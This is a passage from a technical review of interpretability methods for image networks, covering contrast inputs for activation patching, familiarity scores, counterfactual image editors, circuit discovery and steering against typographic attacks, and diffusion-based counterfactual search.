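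Their own objection concerns the third step. People expect an explanation to reflect what a network has learned from data. On an input unlike anything in the data, the network's response depends heavily on things it did not learn, such as its random starting weights and its designers' choices. In their example, a network learns to label single words as positive or negative. An experimenter then "removes" a word by replacing it with a placeholder that never appeared in training. Every explanation compares the network's response to a word with its response to the placeholder, but nothing in the data determined the response to the placeholder.

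This argument still holds for a single network. The placeholder did cause the change, but the change reveals little about how the network uses words. To solve the problem, Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of every text during training. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six collections of texts, and raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points.

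Ordinary networks also seemed easier to explain than they should have. One test looks for a small set of words that preserves the network's confidence when all other words are masked. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a random search found sets that did not lower an ordinary network's confidence, but the best sets it found for a network trained with masks lowered confidence by 15 points. Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to the odd inputs, which make it easier to find combinations that push confidence to 0 or 1. An experimenter who searches among invalid inputs is therefore likely to find features that look decisive.

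More realistic replacements did not solve the problem. Hase and colleagues also filled the gaps with plausible words from a language model and averaged the results, but accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best placeholder. They use accuracy as a sign of how familiar an input is, but a plausible word can also change the right answer. If "dull" fills the gap in "a ___ film", the review becomes negative. This is a fault in a method meant to remove information, but it is the purpose of the edit in a contrast pair, as long as the experimenter chooses the new word.

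In activation patching, an odd contrast input is a problem for both the contrast activations and the contrast output, because it supplies both. This may be why Golovanevsky and colleagues found different parts of the network with noisy pictures than with pairs of real photographs. Their comparison can't prove this, because nobody knew the right location beforehand. Even with two valid inputs, patching can produce abnormal activations, because it combines activations from two different runs.

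### When an odd input is acceptable

The objection does not rule out every unusual input. The vision transformer that kept its answers with tokens missing shows that some departures from the training data do little harm. Rare inputs also occur in deployment, as when snow covers a road sign or dirt on a lens hides the corner of a robot's view. If a network misreads a sign half covered with snow, that is a real decision, and an experimenter may want to locate it because training included few such signs. The third step of the objection applies only when someone uses an odd input to draw conclusions about ordinary ones.

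Likelihood also conflicts with minimality. Repainting a stop sign blue changes its colour but keeps its outline, and the result is improbable because real stop signs are nearly always both red and eight-sided. Requiring every input to be likely would rule out the only edits that can show which of the two a network relies on, so it is better to accept the blue sign and add a control, such as painting a nearby wall the same blue. If painting the wall also changes the decision, the network may be reacting to the strange colour, and the blue sign is weak evidence that it relies on red.

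The other four requirements allow fewer exceptions. If two camera images show a cup in inconsistent positions, the network's response may depend on how it combines the images, so the input doesn't isolate any feature of the cup.

### Rule checkers and familiarity scores

If a domain has explicit rules, a program can check whether an edited input follows them. A chess program can count the kings and look for impossible checks, so it would reject the board with two white kings. It would probably accept the bishop on a1, because proving that no game leads to a position is much harder than inspecting the position. The experimenter can avoid that problem by making legal moves from a real position instead of placing pieces by hand. Similarly, the experimenter can run a robot simulator forward from a normal start until the cup is in the desired place.

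No set of rules defines a valid photograph, so researchers have tried to measure how familiar a picture is. A generative model, which learns to produce pictures like those in its training data, can often assign a probability density to any picture. A low density is meant to indicate an invalid input, but unfamiliar pictures can also receive high densities. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, that gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers, which were absent from their training data.

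Simpler pictures tend to receive higher densities. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the pictures that diffusion models, a common type of image generator, rate as most probable, and found cartoon-like drawings and blurry images, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a picture raised its density. On a collection of faces, the density estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in each picture. An experimenter who chose edits by density would therefore tend to prefer a blurred patch to a realistic one.

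The most probable outcome can be unlike anything that normally occurs. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. It is 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. But there are about 17 trillion sequences with 90 heads, so results close to 90 heads are normal, while 100 heads turns up about once in 38,000 attempts. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether an input's density is close to the values for real data, and treats unusually high density as a warning too. This test caught several cases that plain density scores had missed. It can still miss a strange picture with an ordinary density, because it reduces each picture to one number.

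Another approach uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to restore it. The score is the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction, which should be large for strange inputs if the network was trained on normal data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that this can fail completely. Suppose every normal input is a pair of equal numbers between 0 and 1, such as (0.3, 0.3). A linear autoencoder learns to store one number and write it out twice. It restores (1000, 1000) perfectly, so that input scores 0 despite being far from all the data. The pair (0.5, 0.6) is much closer to the data, but its best reconstruction is (0.55, 0.55), so it gets a worse score of 0.005.

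Bouman and Heskes found similar failures in more complex autoencoders, including perfect reconstruction of inputs that lie between two separate groups of normal data. According to *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), an autoencoder can also lose kinds of variation that are normal for only one group, which would cause the opposite error by making valid inputs look abnormal.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs to agents that learn by trial and error, likewise warns against reading reconstruction error as a probability. It includes an alternative that trains several networks on different samples of the same data and measures how much their predictions differ. The predictions often differ more where there is little data. Some of its detectors also take a transition or a stretch of an episode as input, so they can detect a jump that no single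 frame would reveal. These scores are useful for finding suspicious edits that a person should inspect, but none of them proves that an input is valid.

### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

When a trained network edits the pictures, an experimenter can test the editing network as well as its pictures. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives three checks from the mathematics of causation. It treats a picture x as g(ε, pa), where pa is the factors the experimenter can set, such as whether a person is smiling, and ε is everything else, including the person's identity and the background. A sound edit changes pa and leaves ε unchanged.

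Let f(x, pa, pa*) be the picture that the editor returns when its task is to change the factors from pa to pa*. A perfect editor satisfies three equations:

- Composition: f(x, pa, pa) = x
- Reversibility: f(f(x, pa, pa*), pa*, pa) = x
- Effectiveness: Pa(f(x, pa, pa*)) = pa*, where Pa reads the factors from a picture

In the composition test, the experimenter runs the whole editing procedure but sets every factor to the value it already has. Nothing should change, so any difference between the original and the result is a side effect of the editor. Monteiro and colleagues also repeat this edit many times, which makes small side effects, such as a gradual loss of detail, easier to see.

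For a contrast pair, the sham edit should also go through the network under study. Suppose the log odds of "smiling" are +4 for the original photograph, +1 for the sham edit and −4 for the real edit. Three points of the eight-point drop then come from the editor, not the smile. The experimenter can remove much of this error by using the sham edit as the clean input, so that both members of the pair carry similar side effects. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) likewise measure how well a face keeps its identity by comparing the edited face with the sham edit instead of the original photograph.

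Reversibility requires an edit and its opposite to cancel out. If an editor adds glasses to a face and then removes them, the original face should return. The requirement applies only if the first edit destroys no information. Dark glasses hide the colour of the eyes, so even a perfect editor could not restore it from the edited picture alone. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that, for most real pictures, it is hard to know whether an edit should be reversible.

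Effectiveness tests whether the intended change took place. Researchers usually train a classifier to read the factors from the edited picture. Monteiro and colleagues warn that this classifier may rely on shortcuts. If most people with glasses in the data are old, it may report glasses whenever a face has wrinkles. They suggest resampling the data so that age and glasses are no longer linked, which works only if every combination of the two occurs in the data. The classifier should also be separate from the network under study, because otherwise an adversarial edit that fools the network would count as a success.

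Measuring every factor after editing one helps to expose fat-hand edits, which also alter factors they weren't meant to change. In early experiments by Rasal and colleagues, changing a person's smile sometimes also removed hair or glasses, because these features were correlated in the training data. The researchers reduced the problem by giving the editor more attributes, such as baldness and hats, to hold constant.

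An editor has to pass all three checks. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that an editor that always returns the original picture gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. Rasal and colleagues found a similar case, an earlier editor that preserved handwritten digits well but produced the intended digit in only 17% of its edits.

Their own editors had the opposite problem. Many image generators use guidance, a setting that exaggerates the requested attributes so that the generator doesn't ignore them. In one of the editors, doubling the guidance raised effectiveness on the digits from 99.6% to almost 100% but tripled the composition error. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits composition as ill-defined for guided generators. The sham edit is still worth running for a contrast pair, because the side effects of guidance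 will be in the contrast input even if composition is ill-defined.

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter version, in which changing several factors one at a time should give the same result as changing them all at once.

Even an editor that passes every check can produce a bad contrast input. Suppose it darkens the background slightly whenever it adds glasses and lightens it whenever it removes them. Sham edits change nothing, the opposite edit restores the original, and the glasses appear as intended. Only a separate measurement of the background would reveal the fault. The checks also don't test whether the requested combination could occur. An editor could add a full beard to a baby's face, leave the rest of the face unchanged, and restore the original when it removes the beard.

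## Editing images by hand: shapes, swaps and inpainting

An experimenter who draws a picture from scratch knows exactly what an edit changed. Flat shapes on an empty background cast no shadows and hide nothing, and if the network was trained on such pictures, both images in a pair are ordinary inputs to it. Experimenters have less control with photographs, because they have to find a second photograph that differs in the right way, mirror the first one, or cut an object out and fill the gap.

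### Shapes that fill their tiles

Most of these studies use vision transformers, which treat each square of a picture as a token. Researchers call these squares patches, but this report calls them tiles to avoid confusion with activation patching. A common design cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 tiles of 32 by 32 pixels. It adds one more token, the classification token, which stands for no particular part of the picture. Successive layers move information from the tiles into this token, which the network uses to compute its answer.

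In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes. Each picture contains 1 to 10 shapes, either squares that fill one tile or rectangles that fill three tiles in a row, so every tile is entirely black or entirely empty. This property, known as patch alignment, makes a shape almost as easy to swap as a word, because removing it changes the input only at known tokens. After training, the network counted the shapes correctly in every picture, including those held back for testing.

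In the simplest pair, the clean picture shows a square and a rectangle, and the contrast picture shows only the square, so the correct counts are 2 and 1. Huang and Chang copied activations between the two runs in both directions, one layer at a time. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the count from a single token's activation.

| Activations copied | Layers where copying changes the count | Layers where a probe reads the count with over 90% accuracy |
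|---|---|---|
| Tiles of the removed rectangle | Early | Final |
| Tile of the unchanged square | Middle | Final |
| Classification token | Final | Middle and final |

In the early layers, copying the rectangle's activations into the contrast run raised the count from 1 to 2, and copying the empty tiles' activations into the clean run lowered it from 2 to 1. In the middle layers, copying the square's activation between the runs had the same effects, even though the square looks identical in both pictures. As in the chess example, searching only the edited part of the input would have missed this step.

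The probes show that a network can hold information it doesn't use. From the middle layers on, the classification token contains a readable count, but copying that token has no effect until the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing new signals from the tiles into the token. Because those tiles belong to the other picture, their signals would overwrite the copied count. In the final layers, the shapes' tiles also contain a readable count, but the network apparently no longer passes it to the classification token.

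The opposite mismatch occurs in the middle layers, where copying the square's activation changes the answer even though probes decode the count from it poorly. Probing is the harder test, since a probe has to distinguish ten counts, while the copied activation only has to shift the answer between 1 and 2.

With more shapes, copying moved the count in the right direction but often not far enough. In one pair, the clean picture showed a rectangle and three squares, and the contrast picture showed only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activations raised the count from 1 to 2 in layers 6 to 8 (of layers 0 to 11). Copying one of the missing squares too raised it to 3 in layers 6 and 7. Copying the rectangle and two squares never produced a 4. Huang and Chang conclude that the count in the middle-layer tiles is inaccurate. The tiles they did not copy may also have kept the count low, because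 those still came from the one-shape picture. The researchers found the same general pattern in 20 pairs, all tested on a single trained network.

### Swapping only a colour or a shape

Removing an object removes its colour, shape and position together. To separate colour from shape, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues trained vision transformers to judge whether two small objects match in both (*Beyond the Doors of Perception*, 2024). They combined 16 shapes with 16 colours and placed each object inside one tile or, for networks with smaller tiles, inside exactly four. They also varied the pixels randomly within each colour so that a network could not solve the task by comparing one pixel from each object.

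The researchers then looked for the part of an object's activation that holds only its colour, or only its shape. They exchanged that part between two pictures:

h′ = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ Rh + m ∘ Rs]

h is the object's activation in the base picture, and s is the activation of an object in a second picture, the source. R rotates both vectors onto new axes. The list m has a 1 for each axis to swap and a 0 for each axis to keep, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and Rᵀ rotates the result back. Training adjusts R and m until the swap changes the network's answer as intended.

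Suppose the base picture shows a red star and a blue star, so the answer is "different". The source picture contains a blue object, and its answer is also "different". If the exchange transfers only the colour, the network should treat both stars as blue and answer "same". If it transferred the source picture's answer instead, the network would still answer "different". A success is more convincing here than with an ordinary contrast pair, whose two pictures lead to different decisions, because neither picture produces the answer "same" on its own.

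The exchanges worked for both colour and shape in the early layers of networks that had started from CLIP or DINOv2, two vision models each trained on more than 100 million images. From layer 5 on, the exchanges did no better than chance. In the first half of the network, the attention heads mostly link an object's tiles to each other. Around layer 6, they link them to the other object, so a new colour added in these later layers probably arrives too late for the comparison.

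A procedure trained to change the answer may do so in a way unrelated to colour. As a control, Lepori and colleagues copied from the wrong object in the source picture, and the exchanges succeeded no more often than chance. For objects covering four tiles, they also shuffled the source tiles during training, so the top right tile might receive its colour from the bottom left. This works only if all four tiles carry the colour of the whole object.

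A harder task exposed a weakness in the image pairs. The network sees two pairs of objects and judges whether they have the same relation (both matching or both not matching). In about half of these cases, transferring the source picture's overall answer would also count as a success. Lepori and colleagues suggest that this may be why the success rate stayed near 50% in the deeper layers. The task produced another case of unused information. From layer 5 on, probes could read whether a pair of objects matched, but adding a "same" or "different" signal to the objects' activations reliably changed the outcome only at layer 5.

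To test whether the results extend beyond flat shapes, Lepori and colleagues rendered 1,024 realistic scenes of objects on a table, some partly hidden. The CLIP network judged 93.9% of them correctly without further training, and its attention shifted from one object to the other at the same layers as before. The other networks were at chance. The CLIP result supports the order of processing in that network, but the evidence from colour and shape exchanges comes only from the tile-aligned pictures.

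Similar experiments are possible on networks without tiles. In the Stanford student project *Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, Bunnapradist trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on three invented categories, each combining two shapes with a background colour. Each edit gave a picture one feature of another category. Bunnapradist then used the same kind of search to try to transfer that feature inside the network and obtain the other category's label. The transfer succeeded in 95% of cases for the background colour, 76% for a shape's colour and 68% for a shape's type.

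Bunnapradist concludes that the network relies most on the background. That is plausible, but changing the background alters about 97% of the pixels, while recolouring a square alters about 1.5%. The edited pictures also put one category's background behind another's shapes, a combination missing from the training data, so they have no correct label, but they do show which feature determines the network's output when two conflict.

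### Objects that ignore the grid

A dog in a photograph may cover 20 tiles, some only partly. Copying one tile may transfer too little evidence to change the answer. Removing one may also leave the answer unchanged because the other 19 hold similar evidence, like the detectors joined by an OR gate.

In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) make saliency maps by taking the activations of one tile from a photograph and inserting them into a run on a blank picture. The tile's importance is the resulting score for the photograph's category. They report that a single tile often carries too little information, so they also copy the activations of its immediate neighbours. This strengthens the signal but blurs the map.

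They also stop copying two thirds of the way through the network, at layer 16 of 24 in the larger models. In the early layers, a tile gathers information mainly from other tiles of the same object. In later layers, it takes in more of the background, so an activation at the dog's position no longer describes only the dog.

The researchers scored the maps by covering or revealing the highest-ranked pixels and recording how the prediction changed. Their method had the best combined score on three of four large networks, and an older method was slightly better on the fourth (35.8 against 33.3). The test uses partly covered or blurred pictures, so it has the problems of masked inputs.

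Moving an object also makes it harder to copy activations between runs. Suppose the contrast picture shows the same cup one tile further to the right. Copying the activation from the cup's old position into the contrast run adds a second cup, though each picture has only one. The experimenter could instead copy from the old tile to the new one, but a tile's activation also encodes its position, so the copy would carry some information about the old location. If the cup moves by half a tile, no tile in one picture matches any tile in the other.

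Experimenters can avoid the problem by replacing an object in place, as with colours and shapes, or by copying all the tiles at once. Copying all the tiles still shows which layer the information matters in, but not where in the picture it matters.

### Borrowed and mirrored photographs

The easiest way to get a realistic contrast photograph is to use an existing one. Golovanevsky and colleagues drew theirs from three collections. One labels each photograph with a subject, a verb and an object, which gave them the puppy and the goat on grass. Another labels objects by their state, so an ancient building can be paired with a modern one. The third contains black-and-white faces labelled by emotion but not by person, so a happy face and an angry face may also differ in age, pose and identity.

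The researchers accept such differences because earlier work found that vision transformers recognize objects against many backgrounds. They think only the labelled content needs controlling. But a background can distort patching results by shifting the scores, even if the answer stays the same. Averaging over hundreds of pairs should remove differences unrelated to the label, but not systematic ones. For example, if goats appear on hillsides more often than puppies do, the hillsides will still affect the average.

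Golovanevsky and colleagues limited the pairs further by using only questions that the model under study had answered correctly. One of their models, BLIP, gave the exact expected answer to 16% of the questions about the subject, verb and object photographs, so its pairs come from a small and probably unusual part of the collection.

They also made some contrast pictures by inpainting, where an image generator fills a marked region to fit its surroundings and a written description. One edit turned a man sitting on sand into a man sitting on a chair. Some results were poor, with extra fingers or large departures from the original. Patching with inpainted pairs still gave a pattern of important layers much like the one from pairs of real photographs. This agreement is reassuring because the two kinds of pair have different faults, with artifacts in some inpainted images and mismatched backgrounds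 in the real photographs, but it extends only to whole processing blocks in BLIP.

Mirroring a picture swaps left and right but keeps the objects and the background. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* uses this edit for questions such as where the dog is in relation to the cat. The researchers selected pictures whose answer was "left" or "right", flipped them horizontally and swapped the answer. They kept a pair only if the model answered both versions correctly. Across seven collections, their main model was right on 90.5% to 100% of the original and mirrored pictures, so the filter discarded few. Mirroring also reverses any writing in the picture, but this matters little when the question is about two animals.

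Mirroring an object nearly always moves it to different tiles and also reverses the contents of each tile, so the researchers copied the activations of all the image tiles together. They also drew simple pairs of images that differed only in the relevant feature. They changed a shape but kept its colour and position to test recognition, and moved the shape but kept everything else the same to test location.

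### Removing evidence and supplying a rival

Replacing a picture with its mirror image or another photograph gives the model evidence for a different answer, while noise or a blank picture removes the evidence for any answer. This difference can reverse an experiment's conclusion, as two tests in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* show. Both test whether a model names an object using the activations of the image tiles or those of the question's words, which may also carry information about the picture.

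In one test, the researchers gave the model a photograph of one object but replaced the activations of the question's words with those from a photograph of another object. The model still named the object in the photograph it was given 96.7% of the time, so the replaced activations had little effect. In the random-pixel experiment described earlier, the words' activations from a real photograph were usually enough for the model to name the object. The words' activations carried information about the object in both tests, but the model used it only when the image contained no competing evidence.

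The test with random pixels shows what the model can fall back on. A researcher who ran only that test might have concluded that the model normally relies on the words. The test with a rival photograph is better evidence of what the model uses on ordinary inputs.

Removing an object from a photograph lies between these cases. In the counting task, removing a shape changes the answer from 2 to 1, which is just as definite. But a classifier trained on a fixed list of categories usually has no category for "nothing". If the experimenter removes a zebra from a field, the classifier still outputs a category based on whatever remains, perhaps a fence in one picture and a tractor in another. The experimenter therefore knows which answer the edit should remove but not which one will replace it.

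### Cutting out the object

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study based on removing objects from images. Its method, Vi-CD, searches for circuits, which are small sets of connections inside a network that are enough to produce a particular decision. Earlier work on image networks had mostly identified important components without tracing which of them pass information to each other.

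The clean inputs are photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. For each category, the researchers took 128 that the network classified correctly. The contrast inputs come from an existing dataset in which a program outlined the object and an inpainting model replaced it with plausible background. They chose inpainting because the evidence for an object is spread over many tiles, so there is no single token to swap.

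Żukowska and colleagues argue that because the rest of the scene stays the same, connections carrying only background information will not differ between the two runs, so the circuit will reflect the object. That suits a study of how the network recognizes a zebra's body, but the circuit will leave out any use the network makes of the savanna. The separation between object and background also weakens in later layers, where background tiles contain information about the object and their activations differ too.

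Inpainting can remove too little or add something new. If someone cuts a fish out of an angler's hands, the hands, rod and lake remain, and the network may still classify the image as "fish". It is therefore necessary to check that the answer changes after the edit, even if the original was classified correctly. Inpainting may also leave new features, for example a smooth area in the shape of the missing animal. Connections that respond to the smoothness would then appear to respond to the animal. A sham edit that cuts out and refills a piece of background of the same size would help to measure this effect.

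### Pruning the connections

In a transformer, each component receives the sum of the outputs of earlier components. An experimenter can therefore change what one component sends to another without changing what it sends to the rest. If r_u(x) is the output of component u on the clean picture x, and r_u(x′) is its output on the contrast picture x′, component v receives:

input to v = Σ [i_uv r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) r_u(x′)]

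The sum runs over all components u that feed into v. The switch i_uv is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Connections outside the circuit thus carry the activations of a scene without the object. The search works as follows:

1. Start with every connection carrying its clean activation.
2. Switch one connection to its contrast activation and measure the change in the logit of the correct category.
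3. If the change is below a threshold, leave the connection switched. Otherwise, switch it back.
4. Repeat with the next connection, keeping the earlier removals in place.

To make the search manageable, Żukowska and colleagues treat all the attention heads in a layer as one receiver, though each head still sends separately. A network with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer then has roughly 2,000 connections. Each connection covers every tile, so objects that span many tiles pose no special problem, but the circuit does not show where in the picture the information is.

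Many small losses can add up, so the finished circuit needs its own test. The researchers ran the network with clean activations only in the circuit and measured how often it still gave the correct category. They call a circuit faithful if it preserves this accuracy, and sparse if it keeps few connections. They chose the thresholds to retain more than 80% of the original performance.

They tested Vi-CD on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer trained to classify photographs, and on OpenCLIP, which matches pictures with text. On ViT-B, Vi-CD kept accuracy nearly perfect with fewer than 10% of the connections. The next best method, EAP-IG, needed about ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy on the two networks. EAP-IG estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, the rates at which the output responds to tiny changes, and averages these estimates over several steps.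 EAP, a version without the averaging, was barely better on ViT-B than removing connections at random. The drawback of Vi-CD is that it has to test every connection at least once.

High accuracy on one category is a limited test, because a circuit that labels every picture "zebra" will score perfectly if all the test pictures contain zebras. Żukowska and colleagues also merged the circuits of two categories and tested the result on pictures of both. The merged circuits could tell the two apart without further training, which is hard to explain if each circuit just pushes every picture toward its own category. Circuits for related categories also overlapped more. Those for two breeds of corgi shared many connections, and the circuit for revolvers resembled those for rifles.

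The circuit found for a category could vary with the photographs used. The researchers repeated the search 20 times per category with different sets of photographs and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard similarity, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. It was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 200 connections each share 150 of them at a similarity of 0.6. Similarity rose steadily as the number of photographs increased from 8 to 128, so some of the variation came from small samples.

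Żukowska and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to duplicate pathways in the network, which is plausible given how the search works. When two connections form an OR gate, the search discards one, which makes the other essential, so the search keeps it. Small differences in the photographs can determine which one is kept. A connection missing from one circuit may therefore still be part of the network's normal computation.

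### Using the circuits to change decisions

If a circuit carries the evidence for a decision, weakening that evidence inside the circuit should change the decision. Żukowska and colleagues tested this with typographic attacks, which are misleading words written on pictures. For example, OpenCLIP may classify a photograph of a dog as an orange if "orange" is written across it. The picture with the word was the clean input, and the original photograph was the contrast input. Such pairs are easier to make than inpainted ones because they don't require filling in the background behind a removed object.

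After finding a circuit for each of 13 words, the researchers averaged the difference between activations with and without the word. This gave a direction v for each component and tile. They then subtracted that direction from the activation h wherever it was present:

h_new = h − α max(c, 0) v, with c = ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖v‖²

Here c measures how much of v is present in h, and α sets the strength of the correction. The table gives the averages before and after steering, as this kind of correction is called:

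| Position of the text | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy on lettered pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Because the researchers chose α to cut successful attacks by about 90%, that reduction is less informative than the loss of ordinary accuracy. Accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points for text on the picture itself and by about 7 for text around the border.

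Controls were necessary because a strong enough correction anywhere in the network might disrupt the attack. Steering the same number of random connections reduced successful attacks much less than steering the circuit did. Steering only connections outside the circuit generally didn't reduce them until it also seriously damaged accuracy, and in some settings it made the attacks more successful. Correcting only the circuit's early layers was effective, so the written word's influence apparently follows an identifiable path from early in the network.

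The evidence is weaker in a second experiment, in which OpenCLIP had to match harmless pictures with captions, some of which contained added words about weapons. The model wrongly chose those captions 11.7% of the time. Steering with the circuits for assault rifles, revolvers and rifles, found from the inpainted pairs, reduced this to between 4.9% and 5.7%. Steering with random connections reduced it to about 9%. The circuits carry more of the relevant information than a random selection, but roughly two fifths of the improvement did not depend on finding the right connections.

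## Searching for image edits with generative models

An experimenter who cuts a zebra out of a photograph must already suspect that the zebra matters. But networks often rely on features that nobody thought to test. For example, a tumour classifier may respond to the stain that one hospital uses on its tissue samples. In such cases, a program can search for an edit that changes the decision, and the experimenter then looks at the edited picture to see which feature mattered.

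Most searches minimize a loss, a number that is small when the edit is good. The usual one is a variant of the formula of Wachter and colleagues, with λ now weighting the distance:

loss(x′) = L_class(f(x′), y′) + λ d(x, x′)

L_class is large when the network f gives the target decision y′ a low probability. The edited picture x′ should also be realistic. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as q(x′) ≥ ε, where q is the probability density of real pictures in the target category and ε is a threshold. Nobody knows q for photographs, so the methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

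### Why searching over pixels produces noise

The simplest search leaves realism out and changes the pixels directly. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* gives the usual procedure, which also serves to create adversarial examples:

x_new = Π[x_old − α sign(∇L_class)]

The gradient ∇L_class contains one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. The search moves every value by a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss. Π then pulls back any value that has moved too far from the original.

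A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a network gives "stop sign" log odds of +4, and the log odds respond to each value at an average rate of 0.01. If every value shifts by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the log odds, they fall by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, to −1.9. The network then no longer detects a stop sign, although nobody can see the change in the photograph.

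The distance term doesn't prevent this. Repainting a sign 40 pixels square, with each value changing by 0.5, gives an L1 distance of 2,400, compared with 590 for the noise, so the noise scores better on both counts. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a geometric reason, close to Freiesleben's, which is that most small changes to the pixels lead away from real pictures.

### Robust classifiers and latent vectors

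One remedy is to take the gradient from a robust classifier, meaning one trained to resist adversarial noise. Its gradients tend to produce changes people can recognize. But most networks of interest are not robust, and retraining one to be robust produces a different network.

*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes DVCE, a method that uses the gradient of a separate robust classifier but keeps its direction within 30° of the gradient of the classifier under study. A small step in that direction has at least 87% (cos 30°) of the effect of an equally long step along the studied classifier's own gradient. But up to half of the step's length (sin 30°) can lie at right angles to that gradient, and this part of the edit may reflect what the robust classifier responds to.

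A second remedy is to search among the inputs of an image generator. A generator g turns a short list of numbers z, the latent vector, into a picture. The search starts from the latent vector of the original picture and changes z instead of the pixels:

loss(z′) = L_class(f(g(z′)), y′) + λ d(g(z), g(z′))

The generator produces mostly realistic pictures, so the search can't easily create arbitrary noise. However, a short vector can't hold every detail. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) tested one such method, DiVE, on portraits. At its original settings, DiVE changed a classifier's decision about smiling in 44.6% of attempts. More search steps raised this to 92.0%, but then a face-recognition network matched 73.4% of the edited faces to the originals, compared with 97.3% in DiVE's published results.

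Cao and colleagues identify two more problems. The gradient can nearly vanish as it passes back through the classifier and the generator, which stalls the search. A search that succeeds usually stops as soon as the decision changes, so an edited 8 that the classifier labels "6" may not look like a 6. In their tests on handwritten digits, a latent-space search reached the target digit 82.8% of the time. A generator that takes the classifier's output as an extra input reached it 94.2% of the time, but every new classifier needs a new generator.

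### Guided diffusion, step by step

Diffusion models create pictures by removing noise in many small steps. They can also edit a photograph if they start from a partly noisy copy, in which the general layout is still present. Jeanneret and colleagues used this in DiME, the first counterfactual method based on diffusion. It works as follows:

1. Mix the photograph x with random noise ε to get z = √α x + √(1 − α) ε. The setting α falls from 1 to nearly 0 over 200 noise levels, and DiME goes only to level 60.
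2. Let the diffusion model remove all the remaining noise without guidance, which gives a clean picture.
3. Run the classifier on the clean picture, and compute the gradient of a loss that combines the target decision with similarity to the original.
4. Return to the noisy picture and remove one level of noise, shifting the result against the gradient.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left. If the decision has not changed, start again with more weight on the target decision.

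The method includes step 2 because ordinary classifiers fail on noisy pictures. When the researchers applied the classifier directly to the noisy picture, only 19.7% of the edits changed the decision, compared with 97.9% for the full method on the same small set of portraits. But step 2 takes a lot of computation. The inner loop takes about 60 steps the first time, 59 the next and so on down to 1, or 1,830 in total, which is close to the 1,800 uses of the diffusion model that the researchers report for each edit.

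Later methods reduced this computation. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) introduced FastDiME, which estimates the clean picture in one step and is about 20 times faster. *MaskDiME* (2026) also limits the edit to a region it selects using the classifier's gradients. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a version of DVCE that works on compressed pictures. ACE, another method by Jeanneret and colleagues, builds an adversarial attack and passes it through the diffusion model, which turns the noise into a more meaningful change.

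### Smoothing the classifier's response

A realistic edit can still be adversarial. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that adversarial examples exist on the data manifold too. These are realistic pictures in small regions where the classifier has generalized badly, and a search that follows the classifier's gradient can end up in such a region.

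The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), follows the gradient of a second network, which is trained to imitate the original classifier but with output that changes more smoothly. SCE passes this gradient through a diffusion model and restores the original pixels in parts of the picture after every step. It stops when the original classifier's decision changes. It can then look for a second edit while locking the features that the first one changed. If the first edit removed a person's bow tie, for example, the second might remove the hat.

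The researchers tested SCE on simple pictures of a small square on a plain background. The correct label depended on the square's brightness, but in training the background's brightness nearly always indicated the same label, and the classifier had learned to use the background. SCE changed the decision for every picture, compared with 31.9% for DiME and 3.4% for ACE. Without the smoothing, SCE's success rate fell to 2.0%. Without the diffusion model, it was 48.5%, and only 41.4% of the successful edits also worked on a second classifier, compared with 96.1% for the full method.

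SCE was less reliable on a harder task. The researchers added a copyright mark to portraits of smiling people and trained a vision transformer to recognize smiles. SCE changed 66.5% of the decisions, and 63.9of those edits transferred to a second classifier. SCE's edits still transferred far more often than DiME's, which changed 90.0% of the decisions but transferred only 15.6% of the time.

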